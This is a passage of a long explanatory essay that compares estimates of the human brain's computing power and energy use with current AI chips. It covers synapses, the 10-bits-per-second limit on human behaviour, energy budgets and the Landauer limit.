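The two totals happen to cover the same range. Adding them only doubles the result, which makes little difference to an estimate this rough.

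The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, so a computer can imitate it with one addition. The high figure allows for more detail. For example, one engineer's model of how the channels at a synapse open and close over 20 milliseconds takes about 40 FLOP.

Models of firing also vary in how much computation they need. A leaky threshold unit without dendrites needs 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this level of detail unnecessary.

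Older estimates mostly assumed far higher firing rates. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations a second. With one signal every two seconds, the same calculation gives about 10^15. Carlsmith prefers the lower rates because spikes use energy. According to one study he relies on, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings may overstate the average firing rate.

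The unreliability of synapses hardly affects the estimated number of operations. If half the spikes that arrive release no transmitter, a program that skips them does half as much work, which is a small change when the estimate already spans a factor of 10,000. Imitating the randomness probably adds little work, since a computer can draw a random number with a few operations. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, was less sure and thought the brain might control the failures in complicated ways.

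Noise also means that the arithmetic can be less precise. The studies Carlsmith cites estimate that a synapse's strength stores between a fraction of a bit and about 5 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. It is therefore fair to compare the brain with fast, low-precision AI chips.

The method leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron affects what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore how the cell produces them. He expects slower signals, such as those from glia and neuromodulators, to add few operations even if they greatly affect behaviour. He is less certain about learning, because neuroscientists do not know what determines when synapses change and by how much.

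### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and that a robot vision program takes about 100 instructions per point to detect an edge or a movement. That makes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

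Both steps of this calculation are weak. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different levels of light, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Size is also only one way to scale from the retina to the whole brain. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), considers mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, which make the whole brain between 10^3 and 10^6 times the retina. Moravec's figure for the retina then gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Estimates based on deep networks that predict the retina's output more accurately are 10^16 to 10^20, although these networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

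Another estimate scales up from the visual cortex, which has roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. A network called EfficientNet-B2 classifies a photograph with about 10^9 FLOP, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Assuming the network does everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. This figure is probably too low, though nobody can say by how much, because the visual cortex also takes part in prediction, movement and learning, and image classifiers make mistakes that no person would.

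Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent, partly because of the minimum energy physically needed to erase information. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower figures.

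His figures estimate how much arithmetic is enough. They don't set a minimum, because a machine designed differently from the brain might need much less. He compares the problem to building a bridge when you have seen only one. You can count the bricks in the old bridge and conclude that 100,000 will do, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Why some estimates are far higher

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. A workshop on brain simulation informally polled its attendees, who were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Most expected the necessary level of detail to be between a network of spiking neurons (10^18 FLOP/s) and a model of the cell's metabolism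 (10^25 FLOP/s).

Part of the gap between these figures and Carlsmith's comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. Many simulations update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, which makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Carlsmith counts only the spikes, so a synapse that receives one spike a second is counted once a second rather than 1,000 times. The rest of the gap depends on how much of the cell's chemistry a simulation must include.

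In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which he called a lower bound. That is about 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each of 86 billion neurons, some 12,000 times Carlsmith's highest figure. The difference comes mainly from how he treats dendrites. He models each neuron as a small convolutional network, which repeats many multiplications at every step.

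Dettmers acknowledges that a computer can imitate the movement of charge through dendrites with much less computation by solving the equations approximately. He chose convolution because programmers know how to train such a network, whereas the approximate simulations cannot learn. This is reasonable for comparing brains with deep learning, but it means his figure is the amount of computation needed for one way of imitating neurons. The deep-network model of a single cortical neuron by Beniaguev and colleagues could also imply a figure of about 10^21 for the whole brain, with the same limitation.

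In Dettmers's estimate, almost all the computing takes place in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, but people can live without it. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born with no cerebellum. She could walk and talk, though unsteadily and with slurred speech, and she lived with her husband and daughter. A machine could evidently have many human abilities without reproducing what the cerebellum computes.

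### What current chips can do

Google's specification for its Ironwood chip gives a peak of 4.6 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, matching each estimate would take the following number of chips.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Ironwood chips |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | less than 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | less than 1 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 22 |
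| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 217 |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | about 230,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | 2.2 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10^43 | 2 × 10^27 |

Only the last two rows are clearly out of reach. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a leading chip ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, so matching his central estimate would have taken ten chips. Real programs usually achieve only part of the peak rate, which might double or triple the numbers in the table.

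A computer needs memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that both would be adequate, and warned that his figures therefore cannot show which actual computers could match a brain. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes. An Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a copy of the brain would need about 520 chips just to store its synapses, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes for its synapses. He did not have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step.

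Moving data is slow as well. A synapse stores its strength and acts on the signal in the same place, whereas a chip has to fetch each number from memory before using it. Ironwood can read about 7.4 terabytes a second, and it could do about 620 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that fetches a one-byte weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the result to a total does only two operations per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

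Companies that run language models avoid much of this waste by processing many users' requests together, so that each weight is used for hundreds of inputs each time it is moved. A simulation of a single brain has only one stream of input, so it can't do this. Moving data is therefore a bigger obstacle to copying a brain than to building a machine around the strengths of chips.

Comparing communication instead of arithmetic gives a somewhat higher estimate. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals per second pass between the brain's neurons, and compared this with how fast computers can follow the links in a large network of data. The computers it examined followed about 1.7 billion links per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. At that ratio, a computer would need between 10^16 and about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain's communication. Carlsmith reports this result without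 having checked it.

A computer with enough hardware would still need the right program. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 how hard it is to work out a program from the hardware. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, in which they could record and change everything. The methods revealed patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

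### A lifetime of learning and a training run

One way to account for the program is to include the computation used to learn it. Training usually takes far more computation than a single use. For example, the network ResNet-152 classifies an image with about 10^10 FLOP, but its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

A person aged about 32 has lived for 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain has done the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP in that time. In a forecasting question of September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the largest published estimate for training an AI model at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the person's lifetime total, and five times the total if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s. The person's total is larger only under estimates like Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s, which gives a lifetime total of 10^30 FLOP.

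People and such models learn from very different material, so computing power alone is not enough to compare them. If it were, the models should already have learned more than any adult. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that people take in 30 to 400 million words by age 20, a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model reads. People also see, touch and move, and can test their guesses on the world.

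The comparison also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that helps it learn, and that structure evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who used his estimates to forecast AI, estimated that all the nervous systems in that history performed roughly 10^41 FLOP, more than any computer could repeat. But engineers do not have to start where evolution did, and evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. The figure for a final AI training run likewise leaves out the experiments that preceded it and the decades of research that its developers inherited.

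### Many neurons and few steps

The best-known count of the brain's neurons comes from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues. They dissolved the brains of four men into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted them in small samples. The average was 86.1 billion neurons per brain, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. In 2025 the mathematician Alain Goriely questioned in the journal *Brain* whether this evidence is strong enough to apply the figure to human brains in general.

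The neuron count comes from only four brains, all male. An error of a third in the count would change the estimates of processing power by a third, whereas the firing rate is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the number of operations per spike by a factor of 100. The number of neurons is also a poor guide to intelligence by itself, since about four fifths of them are in the cerebellum.

Each of these neurons is slow. A spike lasts about a millisecond. Thin axons without an insulating sheath carry spikes at about 1 metre a second, and the thickest insulated ones at up to about 100, so a signal takes between 1.5 and 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Signals take longer to travel between the distant parts of a larger brain. A pulse in an optical cable crosses 100 metres in half a microsecond, so a computer the size of a building can still communicate internally much faster than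 a brain.

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the brain must do a great deal at each step of a computation. A neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to collect its input, fire and affect the next cell. People can recognise a face or a word in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 100 such steps in a row. Computer programs of the day took millions of steps for tasks like these, so the brain could not be running anything similar.

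The time available may be even shorter. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs in front of people and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. The brain's electrical activity differed between pictures with and without animals after 150 milliseconds, which is enough time for about 30 steps.

The 100-step argument limits the number of sequential steps but places little limit on the total amount of computing. If 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses every second, half a second contains 5 × 10^13 of them, or 5 × 10^11 for each of the 100 steps. The steps are also not as simple or separate as those of a program, because processing within dendrites can combine inputs and last longer than one step.

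Modern neural networks, like the brain, do many operations in parallel over relatively few sequential steps. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, passed its input through 96 layers to produce each token, with billions of multiplications per layer. Chips do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers at about 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, or about 540,000 operations per cycle. The brain has far more parts working in parallel, but each of the chip's parts is millions of times faster.

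The difference matters most when each step depends on the result of the one before, because extra neurons or arithmetic units then cannot help. At 5 milliseconds a step, a brain can perform 200 steps a second. A chip that had to wait 600 cycles for data from memory before every step would still perform 3 million. Faster parts are therefore one of the clearest advantages a machine can have, though slow neurons limit brains only in reasoning that cannot be divided into parallel parts.

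### Ten bits a second

The brain is even slower when measured by what a person chooses to do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 possibilities.

Their main example is a typist who copies a text at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. The typist depends on this predictability and slows down sharply when the text is random letters. Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, told The Transmitter that a typist can produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

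Slow fingers do not seem to be the cause. In one competition, people memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one takes in about 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
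|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses take in much more. One of the eye's colour receptors can transmit about 270 bits a second, so 6 million of them can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9, divide it by 10 bits a second, and conclude that the brain keeps only one bit in 100 million. The ratio depends on where the input is measured. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that about 10^7 bits a second leave the retina, and the brain keeps about one in a million of those.

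Zheng and Meister rejected the idea that noisy neurons could explain the slowness. A single neuron conveys about 2 bits per spike, so even one that fires a few times a second can transmit as much as the whole person. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond. They also found little sign that the brain has duplicate neurons to average out errors. In the retina of monkeys and people, for instance, each point in the visual field has just one neuron of each type, with little overlap.

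One of their examples is less convincing. In an experiment they mention, a single neuron in a monkey's cortex distinguished two visual stimuli as well as the monkey did. The neuron may have been remarkably precise, but it could also have matched the monkey without being very reliable if neighbouring neurons share their noise, as Zohary and colleagues found. The monkey would then gain little by combining many of them. Even so, averaging over 1,000 neurons would account for a factor of 1,000 at most, and the ratio to be explained is between a million and 100 million.

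The main explanation is that people do one thing at a time. The eye and the early visual cortex process the whole image in parallel, but someone given two tasks at once must choose a response to the first before choosing one for the second. Even chess grandmasters consider lines of moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain evolved to steer an animal, which can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time.

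Other researchers have mostly questioned what the figure counts. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious ones such as walking, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Angle, who heads the brain-implant company Paradromics, describes the limit more loosely in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* as less than 50 bits a second, which covers even the fastest activities in the table.

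Sauerbrei's objection does not contradict the estimate of 10 bits a second for typing. Zheng and Meister treat the force and exact timing of each keystroke as noise because they do not affect the text. In dance, the movements themselves are the task, and Zheng and Meister concede that a rate would be hard to define. The rate for speech also depends on the definition. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech conveys about 39 bits a second if one counts sounds, but about 13 if one counts words.

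Another objection concerns whether the limit is permanent. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies to do fixed tasks, so they cannot show what someone could do with a new kind of output. The paper also suggests, however, that even then people may not form their next decision much faster.

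Zheng and Meister calculate that at 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits in 100 years, or less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They put the capacity of the synapses at about 50 terabytes, some 10,000 times more than the brain would ever need to store. If so, a machine with the same knowledge could be far smaller than one that stores every synapse. This assumes that people learn nearly everything through conscious perception. Someone learning to ride a bicycle seems to pick up a good deal that they could never describe, and nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

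The limit of 10 bits per second applies to human behaviour and does not have to apply to machines. By the measure used for the typist, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces about 400 bits per second. This is 40 times the typist's rate, but it does not make the model 40 times as intelligent, because the measure counts choices regardless of their quality. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^14 operations for each bit of behaviour, so its slow output is not evidence that it does little computing.

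## Measurements of energy use in brains and computers

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a leading AI chip uses roughly 12 times as much energy per operation. The need to save energy helps explain why many synapses fail and why brains have not grown larger. Energy constrains machines less, because people can supply them with far more than 20 watts.

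### How the brain spends its energy

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). The brain's power use is calculated from the glucose it consumes. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute in young adults. Glucose yields about 15.6 kilojoules per gram, so this comes to 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts.

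Cells turn glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, and lose roughly half the energy as heat. Much of the ATP goes to pumping ions. A neuron keeps most sodium out and most potassium in, and this imbalance makes spikes possible. Whenever channels open, ions rush through, and the neuron must pump them back, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated that, in rodents, spikes take 47 per cent of the energy used for signalling, the effects of transmitter on receiving neurons take 34 per cent, keeping neurons ready to fire takes 13 per cent, and recycling the transmitter takes 3 per cent.

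Lennie scaled their figures up to the human cortex and included costs unrelated to signalling.

| Use of energy in the human cortex | Share |
|---|---|
| Keeping neurons at their resting voltage | 28% |
| Keeping glia at their resting voltage | 10% |
| Pumping ions back after spikes and synaptic signals | 13% |
| Calcium pumping and transmitter recycling | under 2% |
| Upkeep unrelated to signalling | nearly half |

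Spikes account for a small share of energy use here because the limited energy supply keeps human neurons from firing often. One spike, including its effects on other cells, uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat, mainly because human neurons have more synapses and longer fibres. Lennie calculated that the human cortex can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds. If active neurons fire 50 times a second, only 1 in 312 can be active at once. Carlsmith relied on this study when he chose low firing rates for his estimate of the brain's operations.

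*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, reports that a spike lets in only 25 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum, so older energy budgets overstated how much energy it uses. Yuan, Huo and Fang (2018), in *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, put the energy used by the spike itself at 120 million ATP molecules, about a third of the rodent value that Lennie scaled up. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, synapses probably use the most energy, and upkeep takes only about a quarter as much as signalling. Estimates of upkeep therefore range from a fifth of the total to nearly half, perhaps partly because researchers disagree about what counts as signalling.

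Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the cortex's energy use by purpose. They count combining inputs within a neuron as computation, and sending spikes and releasing transmitter as communication. They estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication.

### Why a synapse that fails can save energy

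By Lennie's figures, each vesicle that a synapse releases uses about 161,000 ATP molecules, mostly to pump ions back out of the receiving cell. Bringing the spike to the synapse takes about 53,000, whether or not the synapse releases anything. A spike that fails to trigger a release therefore wastes about 53,000 molecules but saves the 161,000 that a release would have used.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much information the failures lose. Suppose a neuron contacts another through five synapses, each with one release site and release probability *p*. The receiving cell only has to notice whether at least one of them has released transmitter, which happens with probability *T* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. If the sender fires in a fraction *q* of time steps, the information that gets through per step is

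*H*(*qT*) − *qH*(*T*), where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

*H* measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. With *q* = 0.01 and Lennie's costs, the results are as follows.

| Release probability | Spikes that get through | Bits per spike sent | ATP per spike sent | Bits per million ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 2.9 | 350,000 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 6.3 | 510,000 | 12.4 |
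| 0.5 | 97% | 7.7 | 670,000 | 11.5 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 8.1 | 1,070,000 | 7.6 |

Information per unit of energy peaks at a release probability of about one third. Raising the probability from 0.3 to 1 would more than double the energy used but add only 28 per cent more information. If a spike uses a third as much energy, as newer estimates suggest, the peak moves down to slightly above 0.2. With only one synapse, however, a release probability of 1 would be the most efficient, because no other synapse could transmit a spike that it missed.

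Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, found a similar advantage when many neurons send signals to one cell. The cell turns thousands of inputs into one yes-or-no output. If it fires in a fraction *q* of time steps, its axon can convey at most *H*(*q*) bits per step, and any further information from the synapses is lost.

Suppose the cell adds up many independent inputs that are rarely active, each with a failure rate *f*. Random failures then cause a share of about *f* of the total's variance, so the total retains about ½ log₂(1/*f*) bits about the inputs. This matches the axon's capacity if

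*f* = (1/4)^*H*(*q*).

The best failure rate is about 52 per cent for a cell that fires in 10 per cent of time steps, 67 per cent for one that fires in 5 per cent, and 82 per cent for one that fires in 2 per cent. These values are close to the failure rates that experimenters have measured at many rodent synapses.

The argument depends on the cell simply adding up its inputs. If dendrites process groups of inputs separately, more precise signals could be worth the extra energy. The human connections that Molnár and colleagues recorded are also hard to explain this way. They have about 20 release sites, each with a release probability of about 0.33. If the example above had 20 synapses instead of five, the most efficient release probability would be only about 0.13, so these connections seem to use extra energy to be more reliable.

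Release failures also matter less if the signal is a burst of spikes. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* (Mahajan and Nadkarni, 2020) simulates the unreliable synapses between the CA3 and CA1 regions of the rat hippocampus. Each spike in a burst makes these synapses more likely to release vesicles on the next spike, so a synapse may fail to release any on the first spike and still transmit the burst. In the model, synapses with very different initial release probabilities conveyed nearly the same amount of information while using few vesicles.

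### Tests in cells and model networks

Experiments have tested the idea that synapses give up some information to save energy. In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) studied connections from the thalamus to the visual cortex. They stimulated an axon in a slice of rat brain and recorded the current it caused in a cortical neuron. They then used a computer to inject copies of this signal, scaled to between 0.1 and 3 times its natural strength, into the same neuron along with simulated background activity. They compared input and output spikes to measure how much information got through, and calculated how much ATP the neuron would need to pump sodium back out.

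The information per ATP molecule was highest when the synapses were near their natural strength. A detailed simulation gave the same result, because strengthening the synapses by 20 per cent increased the information by about 16 per cent but the energy use by about 20 per cent.

The recordings come from only six cells, and Harris and colleagues do not claim to have located the peak exactly. In the real cells, unlike in the simulation, the natural strength also came close to transmitting the most information possible, so the recordings can't fully separate saving energy from maximising information. An earlier experiment from the same group gives clearer evidence. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* reports that the connection from the eye to the thalamus was also most efficient near its natural strength, even though it could transmit four times as much information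 if it were stronger.

Both experiments varied the strength of the signal but not the release probability. They support the principle behind Levy and Baxter's explanation but do not test its prediction about failures.

Models of whole networks show that synaptic failures do not automatically save energy. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021) trained three versions of an artificial network to recognise handwritten digits. In the first, each synapse had its own release probability, which rose if learning required large changes at that synapse and fell otherwise. In the second, every synapse had the same average release probability, and in the third, synapses never failed.

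Of the networks Schug and colleagues compared, the one with learned release probabilities extracted the most information per unit of energy. The network with a single fixed probability needed more energy than the network whose synapses never failed. Failures saved energy only because the network could concentrate them at synapses that contributed little. When the researchers removed synapses with low release probabilities, the network lost much less accuracy than when they removed synapses at random. They measured energy use by the average strength of the synapses, which represents the energy used in the receiving cell and leaves out the energy used to send spikes.

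Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, considered four biological ways to make a synapse more reliable and estimated how the energy each requires grows with reliability. They then trained networks to classify images while keeping that energy use low. The networks concentrated their energy on the synapses where errors did the most harm. Reliable synapses tended to receive more spikes and to change less during learning, which agrees with existing recordings.

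The same pattern would appear if synapses tracked the uncertainty about their own best strength, as an ideal statistician would. Malkin and colleagues showed that the two explanations are mathematically related, so the pattern alone can't show whether the brain is tracking uncertainty or just saving energy.

### How noise, energy and wiring limit brains

A brain could fit more neurons into the same skull if its axons were thinner. Faisal, White and Laughlin examined this possibility in *Ion-Channel Noise Places Limits on the Miniaturization of the Brain's Wiring* (2005). Sodium channels sometimes open by chance. The current through one channel hardly affects the voltage in a thick axon, but in a very thin one it can raise the voltage enough to open neighbouring channels and start a false spike. Halving an axon's diameter makes the voltage change from one channel about 2.8 times as large.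 Below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, false spikes become so frequent that the axon is useless for communication.

The average axon in the human cortex is about three times that thick, at 0.3 micrometres. Lennie's figures imply that each cubic millimetre of cortex contains 4 kilometres of axon, which fills about 28 per cent of the space. If all these axons were twice as thick, they would take up four times the volume, and the tissue would swell by about 85 per cent. The energy needed to send a spike along them would double, because it is proportional to the membrane's area, but spikes in axons without an insulating sheath would travel only about 40 per cent faster.

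Adding neurons makes a brain larger, so its fibres have to reach further and each spike uses more energy. Lennie notes that human cortex needs more energy than rat cortex for each spike and for maintaining resting voltages, but uses only a third as much glucose per gram, so a much smaller share of its neurons can be active at once. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* concludes that brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and the biochemical resources they need.

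Doubling the brain's power use would add 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day, which is a serious burden for an animal that has to find its own food. A machine could get the same energy from a socket for about 5 cents a day, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. These limits on brains come from ion channels, long fibres and the food supply, and a machine made of other materials has different limits.

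### Energy per operation

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. Google says a full system of 9,216 Ironwood chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1,100 watts per chip. At its peak of 4.6 × 10^15 operations a second, each chip uses about 2.4 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation.

| Assumed operations of the brain (FLOP/s) | Joules per operation in the brain | Energy per operation, Ironwood compared with the brain |
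|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 | about one eighth |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 | 12 times as much |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 | 1,200 times as much |

The comparison depends more on the estimate for the brain than on the chip. At the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, the chip is more efficient even if real programs run well below its peak rate.

Most of a computer's energy goes to moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), which equals the brain's energy per operation if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Fetching the two numbers from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second, with such a fetch for each, would draw 1.3 megawatts. Ironwood chips that reuse each number they fetch would need about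 240 watts for the same number of operations at their peak efficiency.

Brains and chips both spend far more energy on communication than on computation. Chips that calculate in their memory reduce the energy used for communication in the same way as synapses do, without imitating neurons.

### The physical minimum

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. A computer erases a bit by setting it to 0 whatever its previous value, so two possible states become one. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that the surroundings must then gain at least a matching amount of disorder, in the form of heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

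Neurons and chips both work far above this level. The biological rows below use Lennie's counts and a typical value for the energy of ATP in a cell.

| Event | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Using one ATP molecule | 8 × 10^-20 | 28 |
| Releasing one vesicle, with its effects | 1.3 × 10^-14 | 4.5 million |
| One brain operation, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million |
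| One Ironwood operation | 2.4 × 10^-13 | 80 million |
| One spike in the human cortex, with its effects | 2 × 10^-10 | 67 billion |

Carlsmith uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate the most computing power a machine could need to match the brain. Under this limit, the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. This assumption is plausible because the brain uses millions of times the minimum energy for each signal, so it probably erases far fewer bits than its energy would allow.

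The assumption is not a law of physics. Two billiard balls that collide without friction erase no information, because the collision could run backwards, but a computer still needs arithmetic to predict where they will go. If the brain relied on many such reversible processes, imitating it could take more FLOP than the number of bits it erases. Carlsmith treats the result as a reason to doubt very high estimates. It does count against some, such as Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 FLOP/s for simulating the cell's metabolism, which is more than 1,000 times higher than the result. If Carlsmith's assumption holds, most of that arithmetic would reproduce chemistry that the brain doesn't need for thinking.

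The Landauer limit also doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything. Such a reversible computer would keep enough information at each step to run backwards, and could in principle use less energy per step than the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

### Whether the brain is close to the optimum

A several-million-fold gap suggests there is a lot of room for more efficient machines. Jacob Cannell disputed this in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong. He argued that the Landauer limit is the wrong standard because a brain does more than erase single bits. Its synapses also perform analog operations and its signals travel along wires, both of which need far more energy than the Landauer minimum.

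An analog signal has to stand out from thermal noise, and each additional bit of precision requires about four times as much energy. By this rough rule, a signal with 8 bits of precision needs about 4^8 × *kT*, or 2.8 × 10^-16 joules. That is about 95,000 times the Landauer limit and about 1/70 of the brain's energy per operation, assuming the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. A signal with 5 bits of precision would need only about 1,500 times the limit.

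Charging a millimetre of ordinary wire on a chip to 1 volt takes even more energy, about 10^-13 joules, or more than 30 million times the Landauer limit. By Lennie's figures, a spike uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per millimetre of axon, or perhaps a third of that by newer estimates. The energy used in wiring can therefore account for the whole gap between the brain's energy use and the Landauer limit. But an axon does not seem to use less energy per pulse than a metal wire, so these figures are only weak evidence that evolution found the best possible wiring.

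*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply on the same forum, rejects the claim that physics requires such energy use. Thermodynamics sets no fixed amount of energy per millimetre for sending a bit, and the amount used depends on how the computer is built. A wire that needs less voltage uses less energy, and light can travel along a glass fibre for kilometres with little loss.

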